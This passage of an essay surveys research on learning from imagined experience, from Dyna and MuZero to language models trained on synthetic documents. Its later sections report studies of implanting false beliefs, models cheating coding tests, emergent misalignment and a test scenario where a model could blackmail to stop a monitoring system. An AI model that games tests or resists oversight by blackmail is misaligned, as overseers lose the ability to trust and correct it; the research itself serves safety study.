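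The rat used real evidence about one port and what it knows to draw a conclusion about the other, so it has not mistaken something imagined for evidence. Its update is as good as its estimate of the correlation between the ports. An earlier study of people, *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task* (2007), used "fictive" for a slightly different signal, the gap between what investors earned and what they could have earned by choosing differently. An investor can calculate that gap once the market has moved, whereas the rat has to estimate what it missed.

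*Beyond Experience* reports that the model fits the rodents' choices better than existing alternatives and reproduces patterns in their dopamine activity. Machine-learning methods partly inspired the rule, according to a related paper, *Fictive Learning Augments Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in the Two-Step Task*. A good fit does not show that a rat pictures the port it did not visit, because a rat that simply lowered one value whenever the other rose would make the same choices.

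### Is a changed preference a changed belief?

Someone who imagines breaking a window and then thinks it more likely that she once did so has changed a belief. The participant who came to like Sally is harder to classify, because she may still know that Sally never wished her a happy birthday. If so, she is like the robot that trained on its simulated crossings and changed the value it gave the bridge, but not its record of evidence.

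She might also have come to believe that Sally is kind, or that meeting her would be fun, but Dabas and colleagues did not ask about such beliefs. The expectations their participants formed during the task were about how pleasant the next imagined encounter would be, which the high-reward names did predict well.

In most of the scenes, the acquaintance did not cause what happened, which counts against the idea that participants were learning about Sally's character. Even if it were real, a pleasant event that Sally had nothing to do with would be poor evidence that she is kind, so a participant who likes her more because of it probably did not reach that feeling by reasoning. To find out whether participants' beliefs also changed, researchers could ask them before and after the experiment to predict something Sally will actually do, such as whether she would return a borrowed bike undamaged.

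## How do artificial agents use simulated experience?

Dabas and colleagues had to infer from ratings and choices what imagining Sally had changed. With an artificial agent, engineers can look up which stored numbers, if any, a simulation has changed.

Many artificial agents use *reinforcement learning*, in which they try actions, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behaviour to earn more. This can take an enormous amount of experience. The program DQN, for example, needs 200 million samples to learn to play arcade games (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*). A delivery robot cannot make 200 million trips, so its designers want it to learn more from each one.

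### Training on imagined steps

The classic form of background planning is Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. Suppose, for example, that our robot has to leave a depot. It starts at A, and a corridor leads through B and C to the main exit. Driving out from C earns a reward of 1, while leaving by a side door at A earns only 0.5. The corridor is too narrow to turn round in, so at B and C the robot can only drive forward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount of 0.9.

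The robot stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. It adjusts these values with a rule called *Q-learning*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount and α is the learning rate. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action in the next state. The bracket is a prediction error, as in the model of how people came to like Sally, but here the robot compares its old value with the reward plus its own estimate of what will follow. Using one stored estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can set α to 1, so each update replaces the old value with r + 0.9 × the best next value.

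The version of Dyna that uses this rule, Dyna-Q, repeats four steps:

1. Take a real action and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Apply the Q-learning update to what happened.
3. Enter what happened in the world model.
4. Pick a state visited before and an action taken there before, get the predicted reward and next state from the model, and apply the same update. Do this several times.

All the robot's values started at 0, but it has used the side door once, so that door now has a value of 0.5. On its next trip it tries the corridor. Driving from A to B gives no reward, and B's value is still 0, so the value of driving forward from A stays at 0. The same happens at B. Driving out from C gives the reward, so C's value becomes 1.

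A robot without a model would now need two more trips through the corridor, one to raise B to 0.9 and another to raise A to 0.81. It would have to take both trips even though its stored values still favoured the side door. The Dyna robot can make the same updates while it is parked outside. When it picks B, the model predicts C, and B's value becomes 0.9 × 1. When it later picks driving forward from A, that value becomes 0.9 × 0.9. It may pick A before B has any value to pass back, but on average nine imagined steps are enough. The robot then stores 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for driving forward from C, B and A, and it takes the corridor on its next trip.

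### Planning at the moment of choice

A second robot has the same model of the depot but no stored values. It uses *model-predictive control*, a decision-time method in which the agent simulates several sequences of actions from its present state, carries out the first action of the best sequence, checks where it ended up, and plans again. Replanning after each action lets it correct for anything that did not go as predicted.

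At A, the second robot simulates the side door and gets 0.5. It also simulates driving forward three times and gets 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Because 0.81 is higher, it drives to B, and it discards both results. At B it plans again and gets 0.9. It makes the same choices as the Dyna robot, but afterwards it has no record that A was worth 0.81.

Simulating every sequence soon becomes impossible when there are many options. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 27,000 sequences of three moves and more than 20 million of five. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which many game-playing programs use, concentrates on promising sequences. Each simulation starts from the present position and follows moves that have done well or have been tried only a few times. When it reaches an untried move, it adds the resulting position to a growing tree, estimates that position's value, and uses the estimate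 to revise the value of every move that led there. After a fixed number of simulations, the program usually plays a move it has explored often.

### Closing the corridor

Suppose a shutter comes down between B and C, and engineers correct both robots' models. Driving forward from B now leaves the robot at B with no reward.

The planning robot changes its choice at once. It simulates both routes, gets 0 for the corridor and 0.5 for the side door, and leaves by the side door. The trained robot compares its stored values, finds 0.81 for the corridor, and drives up to the shutter.

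More imagined steps would gradually fix this. When the trained robot next picks B, the corrected model predicts no reward and a next state of B, so B's new value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The next update gives 0.73. Each update lowers the value by only a tenth because the robot estimates B's value from B's own old value. It takes five imagined steps at B and then one at A to lower the value of driving forward from A to 0.48, which is below the value of the side door. If the robot picks at random, this requires 21 imagined steps on average.

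A computer can run 21 updates almost instantly, but an agent with a large neural network may have to revise its values for a vast number of states. The planning robot, however, has to simulate before every move, while the trained robot only compares two numbers. The planning robot also benefits only because somebody corrected its model.

### What the stored values absorb

After one trip through the corridor, the Dyna robot's model already implied the figure of 0.81. The robot used nine imagined steps to calculate the figure and store it for quick use, much as someone might calculate a digit of π and write it down. Only real steps change the model in Dyna-Q, so the figure is still based on that one trip.

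In this small example, the imagined steps also just repeat real ones, because the model is a table of what the robot has seen. Engineers can get the same effect without a model by storing real steps and training on them again, which they call *experience replay*. A model can offer more when it generalises to steps that the agent has not taken. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (Smith and Wellman, 2023) mentions research in which medium-length simulations from an imperfect model were better than retraining on stored real experience, but short ones were not.

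Smith and Wellman used Dyna in games with several players, including one where players pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. The players' policies trained partly on play simulated by a world model, which learned how the game worked from real play. Compared with a standard method without a world model, this approach needed substantially fewer real experiences and found strategies that left players with less to gain by switching to another strategy.

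### Values for places that do not exist

A model that generalises can also predict states that cannot occur. Aminmansour and colleagues illustrate this with BorderWorld, a grid surrounded by a wall that the agent cannot enter. Over most of the grid, moving west lowers the agent's horizontal position by one. A neural network that learns this pattern may apply it next to the wall and predict that the agent will move into it.

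That small mistake can spoil the agent's values. The agent can never enter the wall, so real experience cannot correct the value it stores for that position. That value is whatever it started with, or whatever the network estimates from neighbouring positions. Suppose every value starts at 1, which designers sometimes choose to encourage exploration. An imagined step into the wall then gives moving west a value of 0.9, while heading for a goal ten steps away is worth only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the agent prefers to push against the wall.

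Aminmansour and colleagues call these *hallucinated values*. They suggest that the harm comes from updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones, and they propose running the model backwards. Starting from a state the agent has visited, the model predicts which state and action could have led there, and the agent updates the value of that imagined earlier state using the value of the real one. As it goes further back, it adds up the predicted rewards along the way, but the chain always ends in a real state. If an imagined state lies inside the wall, the update is mostly wasted effort, because the agent will never be there.

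In their experiments, the backward method worked despite an imperfect model in BorderWorld, while earlier versions of Dyna failed. They found the same pattern in three standard test environments not designed to produce hallucinated values. Hallucinated values may not have caused the failures there, because the longer chains also pass rewards back more efficiently. A backward model can also go out of date when the policy changes, because which state probably came before another depends on how the agent usually behaves. The researchers avoided this by collecting the model's training data under a fixed policy.

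Planning at decision time does not remove the problem. Some planners generate a state to aim for, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that most of them accept these targets even when they are impossible to reach. It proposes a separate evaluator that learns to recognise and reject infeasible targets, which improved several kinds of planning agent. In background planning, the evaluator rejects updates that would destabilise the stored values.

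### Correcting a model from its own mistakes

Unlike Dyna's imagined steps, Hallucinated Replay, which pairs an imagined starting point with a real outcome, changes the world model itself.

In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie (2016) uses a simple video game to explain the need for self-correction. A spaceship moves along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for each hit, plus another 10 for hitting a bullseye that moves back and forth across the target. The model's only input is the current screen, so it cannot predict which way a bullseye in the middle will move next. It can predict the rest of the game perfectly.

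This flaw matters for planning, even though the agent can score without hitting a bullseye. To plan, the agent uses the model to predict a screen, then uses that prediction to predict the next one, and so on. One misplaced bullseye produces a screen unlike any in the training data. The model predicts badly from that screen, so the next one is even less like the training data. After a few steps, the targets themselves tend to disappear. In Talvitie's example, the model with the lowest possible one-step error is almost useless for planning.

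Hallucinated Replay runs the model alongside the real game with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the game's actual next screen from the model's own flawed one. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this *self-training* because the simulation both uses and alters an internal model.

In Talvitie's tests, the agent simulated 50 random sequences of up to 15 steps before every move. When the bullseyes moved, the agent learned to play well with hallucinated training but failed with the standard method. The standard method did better when the bullseyes stayed still, which made a perfect model possible.

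The technique works poorly in a world that involves chance. Suppose a game tosses a coin once and then shows the same side forever. Even a perfect model's simulated toss will differ from the real one half the time. If the model generates tails and the real coin lands heads, the model correctly predicts that tails will stay tails, but training compares this prediction with the real heads and counts it as an error. Our robot's bridge, which is sometimes clear and sometimes blocked, would cause the same problem.

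Even when the environment has no randomness, the corrections can make a model worse. If the model imagines a screen with no targets and the real screen has three, the correction trains it to predict that targets can appear from nowhere. It then imagines stranger screens, which lead to more bad corrections. Talvitie found that this caused performance to collapse when a single model trained on long simulations. Using a separate model for each step ahead prevents the problem, and keeping the simulations short also helped in these tests.

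### Training on the results of a search

Many systems both plan at decision time and train on the result. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, mastered chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a set of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. After the game, training adjusts the network's preferred moves towards those the search favoured, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search.

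AlphaZero discards most of each search and keeps only the result, which it uses to train its policy. In the depot, a robot that worked this way would simulate the corridor and the side door, choose the corridor, and train its policy to favour the corridor from A next time. If the shutter then came down, the robot's search would find the side door, but its policy would still favour the corridor until it was trained further.

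AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules as its world model, while its successor, MuZero, learns a model from play. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) examined MuZero's components to see where planning helped. They tested it on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and three simulated bodies that had to move or balance.

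MuZero can use its search to set its policy's training targets, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves in the final test. The researchers switched these uses on and off and scored the results on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0 and the full system gets 100.

| Version | Search sets training targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves in the test | Median score |
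|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit came during training. In the Data version, search never supplies a training target and helps only by choosing better moves, which lead the agent into situations it can learn more from. Simulated outcomes therefore affect what enters the evidence record, but the record contains only real events.

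Searching during the final test added less than ten points overall, although it was crucial in Go and in one of the balancing tasks. During training, searching only two moves ahead was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go.

Longer searches could make agents perform worse. With 625 simulations per move, many more than in training, trained agents' median score fell by 4.7 points. Errors in the learned model were not the main limitation, since replacing it with a perfect simulator raised scores by only about two points. Inaccurate stored values were part of the problem. A simpler search that tried every move in turn, including ones the policy would hardly ever choose, performed very badly even with the perfect simulator, because the agent had little experience of those moves and its values for them were often wrong.

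### When does each style win?

Alver and Precup compared the two styles more directly, starting with simple agents that store everything in tables. Their decision-time planner makes one round of improvements to a fixed starting policy, while their background planner keeps going until it has the best policy according to the model. They proved that the background planner does at least as well if the model ranks the two resulting policies correctly. If the model ranks them in the wrong order, the decision-time planner does at least as well, because it relies less on the misleading model.

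One experiment tested this by giving both planners ten models of a small grid. The first model put the goal where it would mislead them most, and later models moved it step by step to the right place. Over 100 runs, the decision-time planner did better with the bad models and the background planner did better with the good ones. When the agents started with a bad model and improved it through experience, the decision-time planner again did better at first, and the background planner did better later.

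With neural networks, by contrast, decision-time planning did as well as background planning or better in a set of small mazes, some with lava to avoid. Alver and Precup attribute this to what each agent trained on. The decision-time agent updated its stored values only from real experience. The background agent had three versions, trained on real steps, simulated steps or both. Simulated steps could slow its learning, and the version trained only on them sometimes never came close to the best possible score, especially in mazes that were hard to model. Looking further ahead hurt the decision-time planner only slightly.

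The decision-time planner also did better when the mazes changed after training. It could plan in a new maze if its model still worked a few steps ahead. The background planner's model kept producing experience that resembled the old mazes until it adapted.

These results can be reconciled with those of Hamrick and colleagues, who found planning most useful for training. Alver and Precup count any agent that plans when it chooses an action as a decision-time planner, even if it also trains a value estimate. Alver and Precup's result shows the danger of training values on steps generated by a faulty model. MuZero also trains on search results, but each search starts from a situation that really occurred, and its value targets include several steps of real rewards. Both studies are compatible with a mixed approach, in which an agent plans from real situations and uses real rewards to correct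 its value estimates.

Neither study shows which style is better in general. Mazes and board games are small, and most of the tasks involve little or no chance. Both studies also predate the large models that developers now train on video.

### Learned models on a larger scale

Dreamer 4, a 2025 system from Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, learns to play Minecraft without playing it during training. It first learns a world model from recordings of people playing, including their mouse movements and key presses. It then trains a policy to imitate the players and improves that policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In the real game, the trained agent found diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but only in a small minority of games.

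Dreamer 4 did all its trial and error in imagination, but its evidence about Minecraft came from the recordings. If no player in those recordings had dug up a diamond, more imagined play would not have shown the agent where to find one.

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, uses its model at decision time. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements. To make an arm move a cup, a person supplies a picture of the cup in its new place. The system tries out sequences of movements in its model and looks for one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. The arm makes the first movement in that sequence, then the system observes the scene again and replans. Planning is easier because the model predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of every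 pixel.

The researchers used the system in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms could pick up and place objects there without further training, so planning a movement did not change the model's parameters.

The two systems did such different jobs that we cannot use them to rank the methods. An agent in Minecraft has to act many times a second and may wait a long time for a reward, so it helps to have a policy ready. A robot arm moving a cup can pause before it acts, and its goal is only a few movements away.

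### Planning without a planner

We can't always tell from an agent's design whether it plans. An agent with a world model and a search procedure can plan at decision time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a *model-free* agent, which has no separate world model, can also learn to plan internally.

The agent plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent is a neural network with an internal state that it revises three times before each move. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more puzzles when they have extra time before moving, but the extra time might have helped for some reason other than planning.

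Bush and colleagues first looked for plans inside the network by training simple classifiers called *probes*. Some probes used the part of the internal state that corresponds to one square of the grid to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Others predicted the agent's own movements. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The combined predictions for all the squares often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

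The routes also developed over time, some growing forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some examples, the agent began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

A probe might pick up information that the agent never uses, so the researchers also changed the agent's internal state. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one, then altered its state so that the probes would predict the long route. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent solved the level by walking the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts, and by pushing a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1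 per cent of attempts, respectively.

I think this is good evidence that the agent's plans guide its behaviour. The evidence that it compares plans by their consequences is weaker, because it rests largely on examples that the researchers interpreted. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, which limits their variety. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in another type of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

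When the Sokoban agent plays, it works out a plan for the level in front of it while its parameters stay the same. This makes it more like the planning robot than the trained robot in the depot, which looks up a stored answer, although the agent's design suggests the opposite. MuZero's design can mislead in the other direction. It has an explicit search procedure, yet on most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tried, the trained agent played nearly as well with the search switched off. Engineers cannot run the same test on the Sokoban agent because its planning is spread through the network that chooses its moves.

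## Do language models keep hypotheticals apart from what they believe?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. If a user asks a model to suppose that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual temperature of about 350°F, it can plan a bakery on that basis. How much of the supposition remains afterwards depends on where the system keeps it.

The *context* is the text the model is working from, including the user's instructions and the model's own replies so far. It is normally discarded when the conversation ends. The *weights* are the network's parameters. A change to them affects every conversation until someone trains the model again. *Saved notes* are files that the surrounding software keeps and copies into the context of later sessions. They last until somebody deletes them, but they affect the model only when the software loads them.

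A language model has no evidence record that engineers can read, as the robot at the bridge did. Its weights combine what it learned from encyclopaedias with what it learned from novels, so nobody can look up whether it holds 450°F as a fact or as part of a story. Researchers instead test what the model says, how it carries out tasks, and what patterns appear inside the network. Saying that a model "believes" something is shorthand for saying that it passes tests like these, which don't always give the same result.

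### Taking its own words as evidence

A model's context can contain both its own sentences and sentences written by people. If the model treats both as evidence, it can become more confident in a claim just because it generated that claim. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *self-delusion* and uses a game to explain it.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Suppose we train a model on records of the expert's games. Given a new record in which the expert opened box 1, the model should predict that the prize was there.

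Now the model plays, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It predicts that an expert would open either box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice like a line from the expert's record, it becomes certain that it has found the prize:

Pr(prize in 1 | choice of 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

It would have been just as certain about box 2. The mistake is to *condition* on the choice, which is right only if the person choosing knew where the prize was. The model should instead treat its choice as an *intervention*, an action that reveals nothing about what came before it:

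Pr(prize in 1 | do(choice of 1)) = 1/2.

This is the difference between reading the barometer and setting its needle by hand.

This can happen even when the experts are imperfect. Suppose the bridge is clear on half of all days, and drivers who have heard a traffic report take it on 90 per cent of clear days and 10 per cent of blocked ones. A model trained on their logs writes "I'll take the bridge" without having heard the report. If it treats its own sentence as evidence, its probability that the bridge is clear rises to 0.9. It should stay at 0.5, because a choice made without the report carries no information about the bridge. The model then sees a van coming the other way, which is twice as likely when the bridge is clear. This is evidence, so the probability should rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If the model has already counted its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 0.95 instead.

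The problem disappears if the model has heard the same report as the drivers, because it then learns nothing new from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues add that rich observations can reduce the problem by revealing most of what the expert knew. Otherwise the model needs to know what causes what, which it may not be able to learn from a record of actions and outcomes. They argue that suitable training signals can teach a model either to condition or to intervene. Their mathematical argument shows that a perfect predictor would make this mistake, but it doesn't measure how often real chatbots do.

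There is some evidence that language models can recognize a text as fictional without using that fact when they answer questions about it. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models answered multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, sometimes after reading an invented paragraph. One option said that the question had no answer because the concept did not exist. Models chose this option much less often than they identified the paragraph as fictional when asked directly. Both measures are based on what models say, so the result shows a gap between two kinds of answer.

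### Is reading a prompt a kind of training?

If a user gives a model a few examples of a new task, the model can often do it without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that the context has the same effect on one part of the network as a small change to the weights would.

The result concerns a layer that combines information from the context, followed by a layer that multiplies its input by stored weights. Suppose the second layer has a single weight of 3. Without the context, its input is 2, so it produces 6. The context changes the input to 4, so the layer produces 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 would also produce 12.

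In a real network the input is a list of numbers, a, and the weights form a table, W. If the context changes a to a′, the layer behaves as if its weights were

W + W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa).

Multiplying this by a gives Wa′, which is what the layer computes with the context in place. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. This is the simplest kind of change to a table, called a *rank-one* update. Networks with connections that skip a layer need an extra adjustment. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other positions in the text and other parts of the network.

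The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any weights and any context, as long as a is not zero, so it would hold even for an untrained network that learns nothing from examples. The equivalent weights also depend on the question, so no single set of new weights represents the model after it has read the prompt. For example, if another question gives an input of 4, which the context changes to 5, the equivalent weight is 3.75 instead of 6.

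The network never computes or stores the new weights, so the weight in the example stayed at 3. A model that reads a supposition therefore makes no lasting update, although for that one question it computes what an updated model would compute.

### Training on documents about a false world

Researchers use *synthetic document finetuning* to put a false claim into a model's weights. They have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted, then train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, it used 40,000 synthetic documents, which cost about $80 to generate, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

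The claims ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a contract, to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, the researchers also tried to persuade the untrained model with a carefully written prompt. A third method, which edits particular associations inside the network, did badly on most tests.

Trained and prompted models both used the false claims in other tasks. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, and the tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. These tests come closer than direct questions to measuring how a model acts, though the models only produced text.

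The difference appeared when the researchers told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked what it actually believed. The prompted models often dropped the claim, as we would expect of a supposition, but the trained ones mostly kept it. Trained models also resisted persuasion better in a four-round debate with another language model. Asking them to reason for longer made little difference, and they rarely changed sides partway through.

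Models held the most implausible claims less firmly. A model taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text, so whether it "believes" the law depends on which test we use.

The researchers also examined the networks' internals with probes like those Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent. They trained the probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probes generally classified the claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But they did the same for prompted models, which abandoned those claims under pressure. This kind of probe therefore cannot distinguish what a model believes from what it is only supposing.

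A stricter test used a smaller model implanted with 20 false and 20 true facts. Probes trained to separate them could pick out most of the false ones but missed the most plausible. One probe had partly picked up a pattern that also occurs with hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have stored some claims rather like suppositions. However, the synthetic documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have relied on those. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference between the true and false facts does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false ones.

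### Making a model forget where it read something

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a prompt have the same effect as training on documents. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before each document stating its fact. They then put a new fact in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as something it already knew.

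An answer counted only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time. That rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. In other tests, the original model often acted on the fact but nearly always said where it came from, and the training taught it to stop mentioning the source.

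The training taught the model to treat whatever is in the tag as known, rather than storing the new fact in the weights, so a different fact in the tag should produce a different "belief". When a user cited authoritative sources against the belief, the model retracted it more often than models trained on the individual fact did.

Sutradhar and Roger then measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the network's internal activity as it answered. The readings were high when the original model dealt with a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as low as for true facts. This suggests that the trained model did not internally represent the fact as false, although the method could miss doubt represented in some other form.

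They also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate further on some tests, but the higher scores are harder to trust because the reward trained the model on much the same thing that the tests measure. When they say a model believes a fact, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

Training a model on a single false fact also made it worse at telling real things from fictional ones, rather like the child in Leslie's puzzle whose idea of a cup grows to include shells. In the test, models completed a sentence about whether something was real or fictional, for 24 of each. The model trained with tags kept most of its ability to tell them apart.

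### Does a warning label help?

We might expect a model to learn less from a document labeled as false. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a notice to every synthetic document, stating that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, a longer notice explained which claims were untrue.

Both notices reduced belief in the most obvious falsehoods. They did little or nothing to stop training from making the models believe more plausible claims, even though the models could easily tell, when the researchers asked, that the documents were untrustworthy.

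An instruction to pretend was much more effective. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with a list of false facts and an instruction to act as if they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model did not believe the false facts. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but did not always prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary, truthful character. This explanation fits the results, but they inferred it from the model's behaviour.

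Labels can also work if a model has learned what they indicate. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers marked definitions with one of two random strings of characters. At first, only the definitions with one of the strings were reliable guides to other examples in the training data. When the model later saw new definitions, it was much more likely to answer questions as if a definition were true if it had the string that had marked reliable ones. A plain English warning may have less effect because training hasn't made it useful for the model to discount the text that follows, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

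Retraction is a natural example of a label that language models often miss. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested models on the titles and abstracts of high-profile retracted articles. The models recognised only 12 to 18 per cent of them as retracted, and wrongly called 0.1 per cent of the other articles retracted. The models had probably come across news of many of these retractions, but may have forgotten it or failed to connect it with the articles. The test covered only what models say about an article's status, and a model that misses a retraction could still doubt the findings.

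### Asking for bad behaviour in advance

The successful pretend instruction resembles *inoculation prompting*, a method for limiting what models learn about how to behave. Developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two groups published papers on the method in October 2025.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programs that cheat by returning the expected answer to a given test without solving the problem. Ordinarily the model learns to cheat too. When the training prompts said that the code should work only on the given test, the model cheated less afterwards and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training. The method also reduced flattery, abusive language and reliance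 on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that the method can be selective. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model replied in English after training, often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

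They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful or deceptive in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect, though the model still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that did not describe the fault did not reduce it.

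Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the training examples less surprising. Training changes a network more when the network gave the right output a low probability. In the usual rule, the push on the right output's score is 1 minus its probability. If we treat a Spanish answer as a single output and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and the model has less to learn because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish.

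Two findings support this account. Tan and colleagues tested an instruction that made sense only if the model knew an invented fact, and it worked only after they had taught the model that fact. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth case, no instruction brought out any cheating, yet some still worked, so surprise may not fully explain the effect.

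The protection is also fragile. In the tests on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often fail to bring out the behaviour they describe, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests. The protection is also incomplete, since Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in a protected model by telling it that it writes insecure code.

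### A belief that later training ignored

Inoculation prompting adds a supposition to the model's context during training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether developers could instead train the supposition into the weights beforehand, so that the model would already be protected during later training.

The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems, rewarding it for passing faulty tests that encouraged cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. The model learned to cheat almost every time and also became more misaligned in unrelated situations, such as one where it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat.

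For the new method, they first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. By the usual tests, the model came to believe this. It spoke favourably of cheating, applied the idea to related questions, defended it in debates, and approved of its own cheating programs more than the original model did.

When it then learned to cheat, it became *more* misaligned than models that had not read the documents. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Some of the difference existed before it learned to cheat, mostly in the blackmail scenario, but the scores also rose a lot afterwards.

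The same idea helped when it was given to the model as a supposition in the context, but failed when it was in the weights as an apparent belief. If the model had held the belief as a person might, learning to cheat should have given it no reason to act badly elsewhere. Tests of what the model said did not predict what it later learned.

Jose and Stastny suggest that training on documents is better at creating links than at breaking them. In a second experiment, the documents described cheating models as preferring to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not seem to make. After learning to cheat, the model judged actions this way more often. But the link between cheating and bad character presumably comes from a vast amount of ordinary text, and the new documents may even have strengthened it.

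Their results come from one model and one set of problems, and larger or better-designed collections of documents might work. The evidence on inoculation prompting is mixed. It clearly worked in Jose and Stastny's own setting, but they cite a similar study that found no measurable benefit.

### Models that write their own training data

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what the model was trained on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets the model decide. After reading a passage, the model writes a *self-edit*, which contains training text and sometimes training settings. Software then trains the model on the self-edit. An outer reinforcement learning loop rewards the self-edits that most improve the model's performance.

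The researchers tested what the model had stored in its weights by asking it questions about the passages without showing it the passages. Training the model on text it had written itself raised its score from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, and worked better than training it on text written by the more powerful GPT-4.1. These scores measure what the model can say, but give little indication of how firmly it would hold to its answers.

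This information came from real passages, and the questions gave the outer loop an external check on which self-edits were useful. Rewriting a passage may put its content in a form that the network can use more easily, much as imagining the glasses made the water-pouring problem easier for people. But if a self-edit contains a plausible mistake, the model will probably learn it along with the rest. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that adding "this is only my inference" would do little to prevent that. A model that kept training on its own text without new passages would also risk model collapse.

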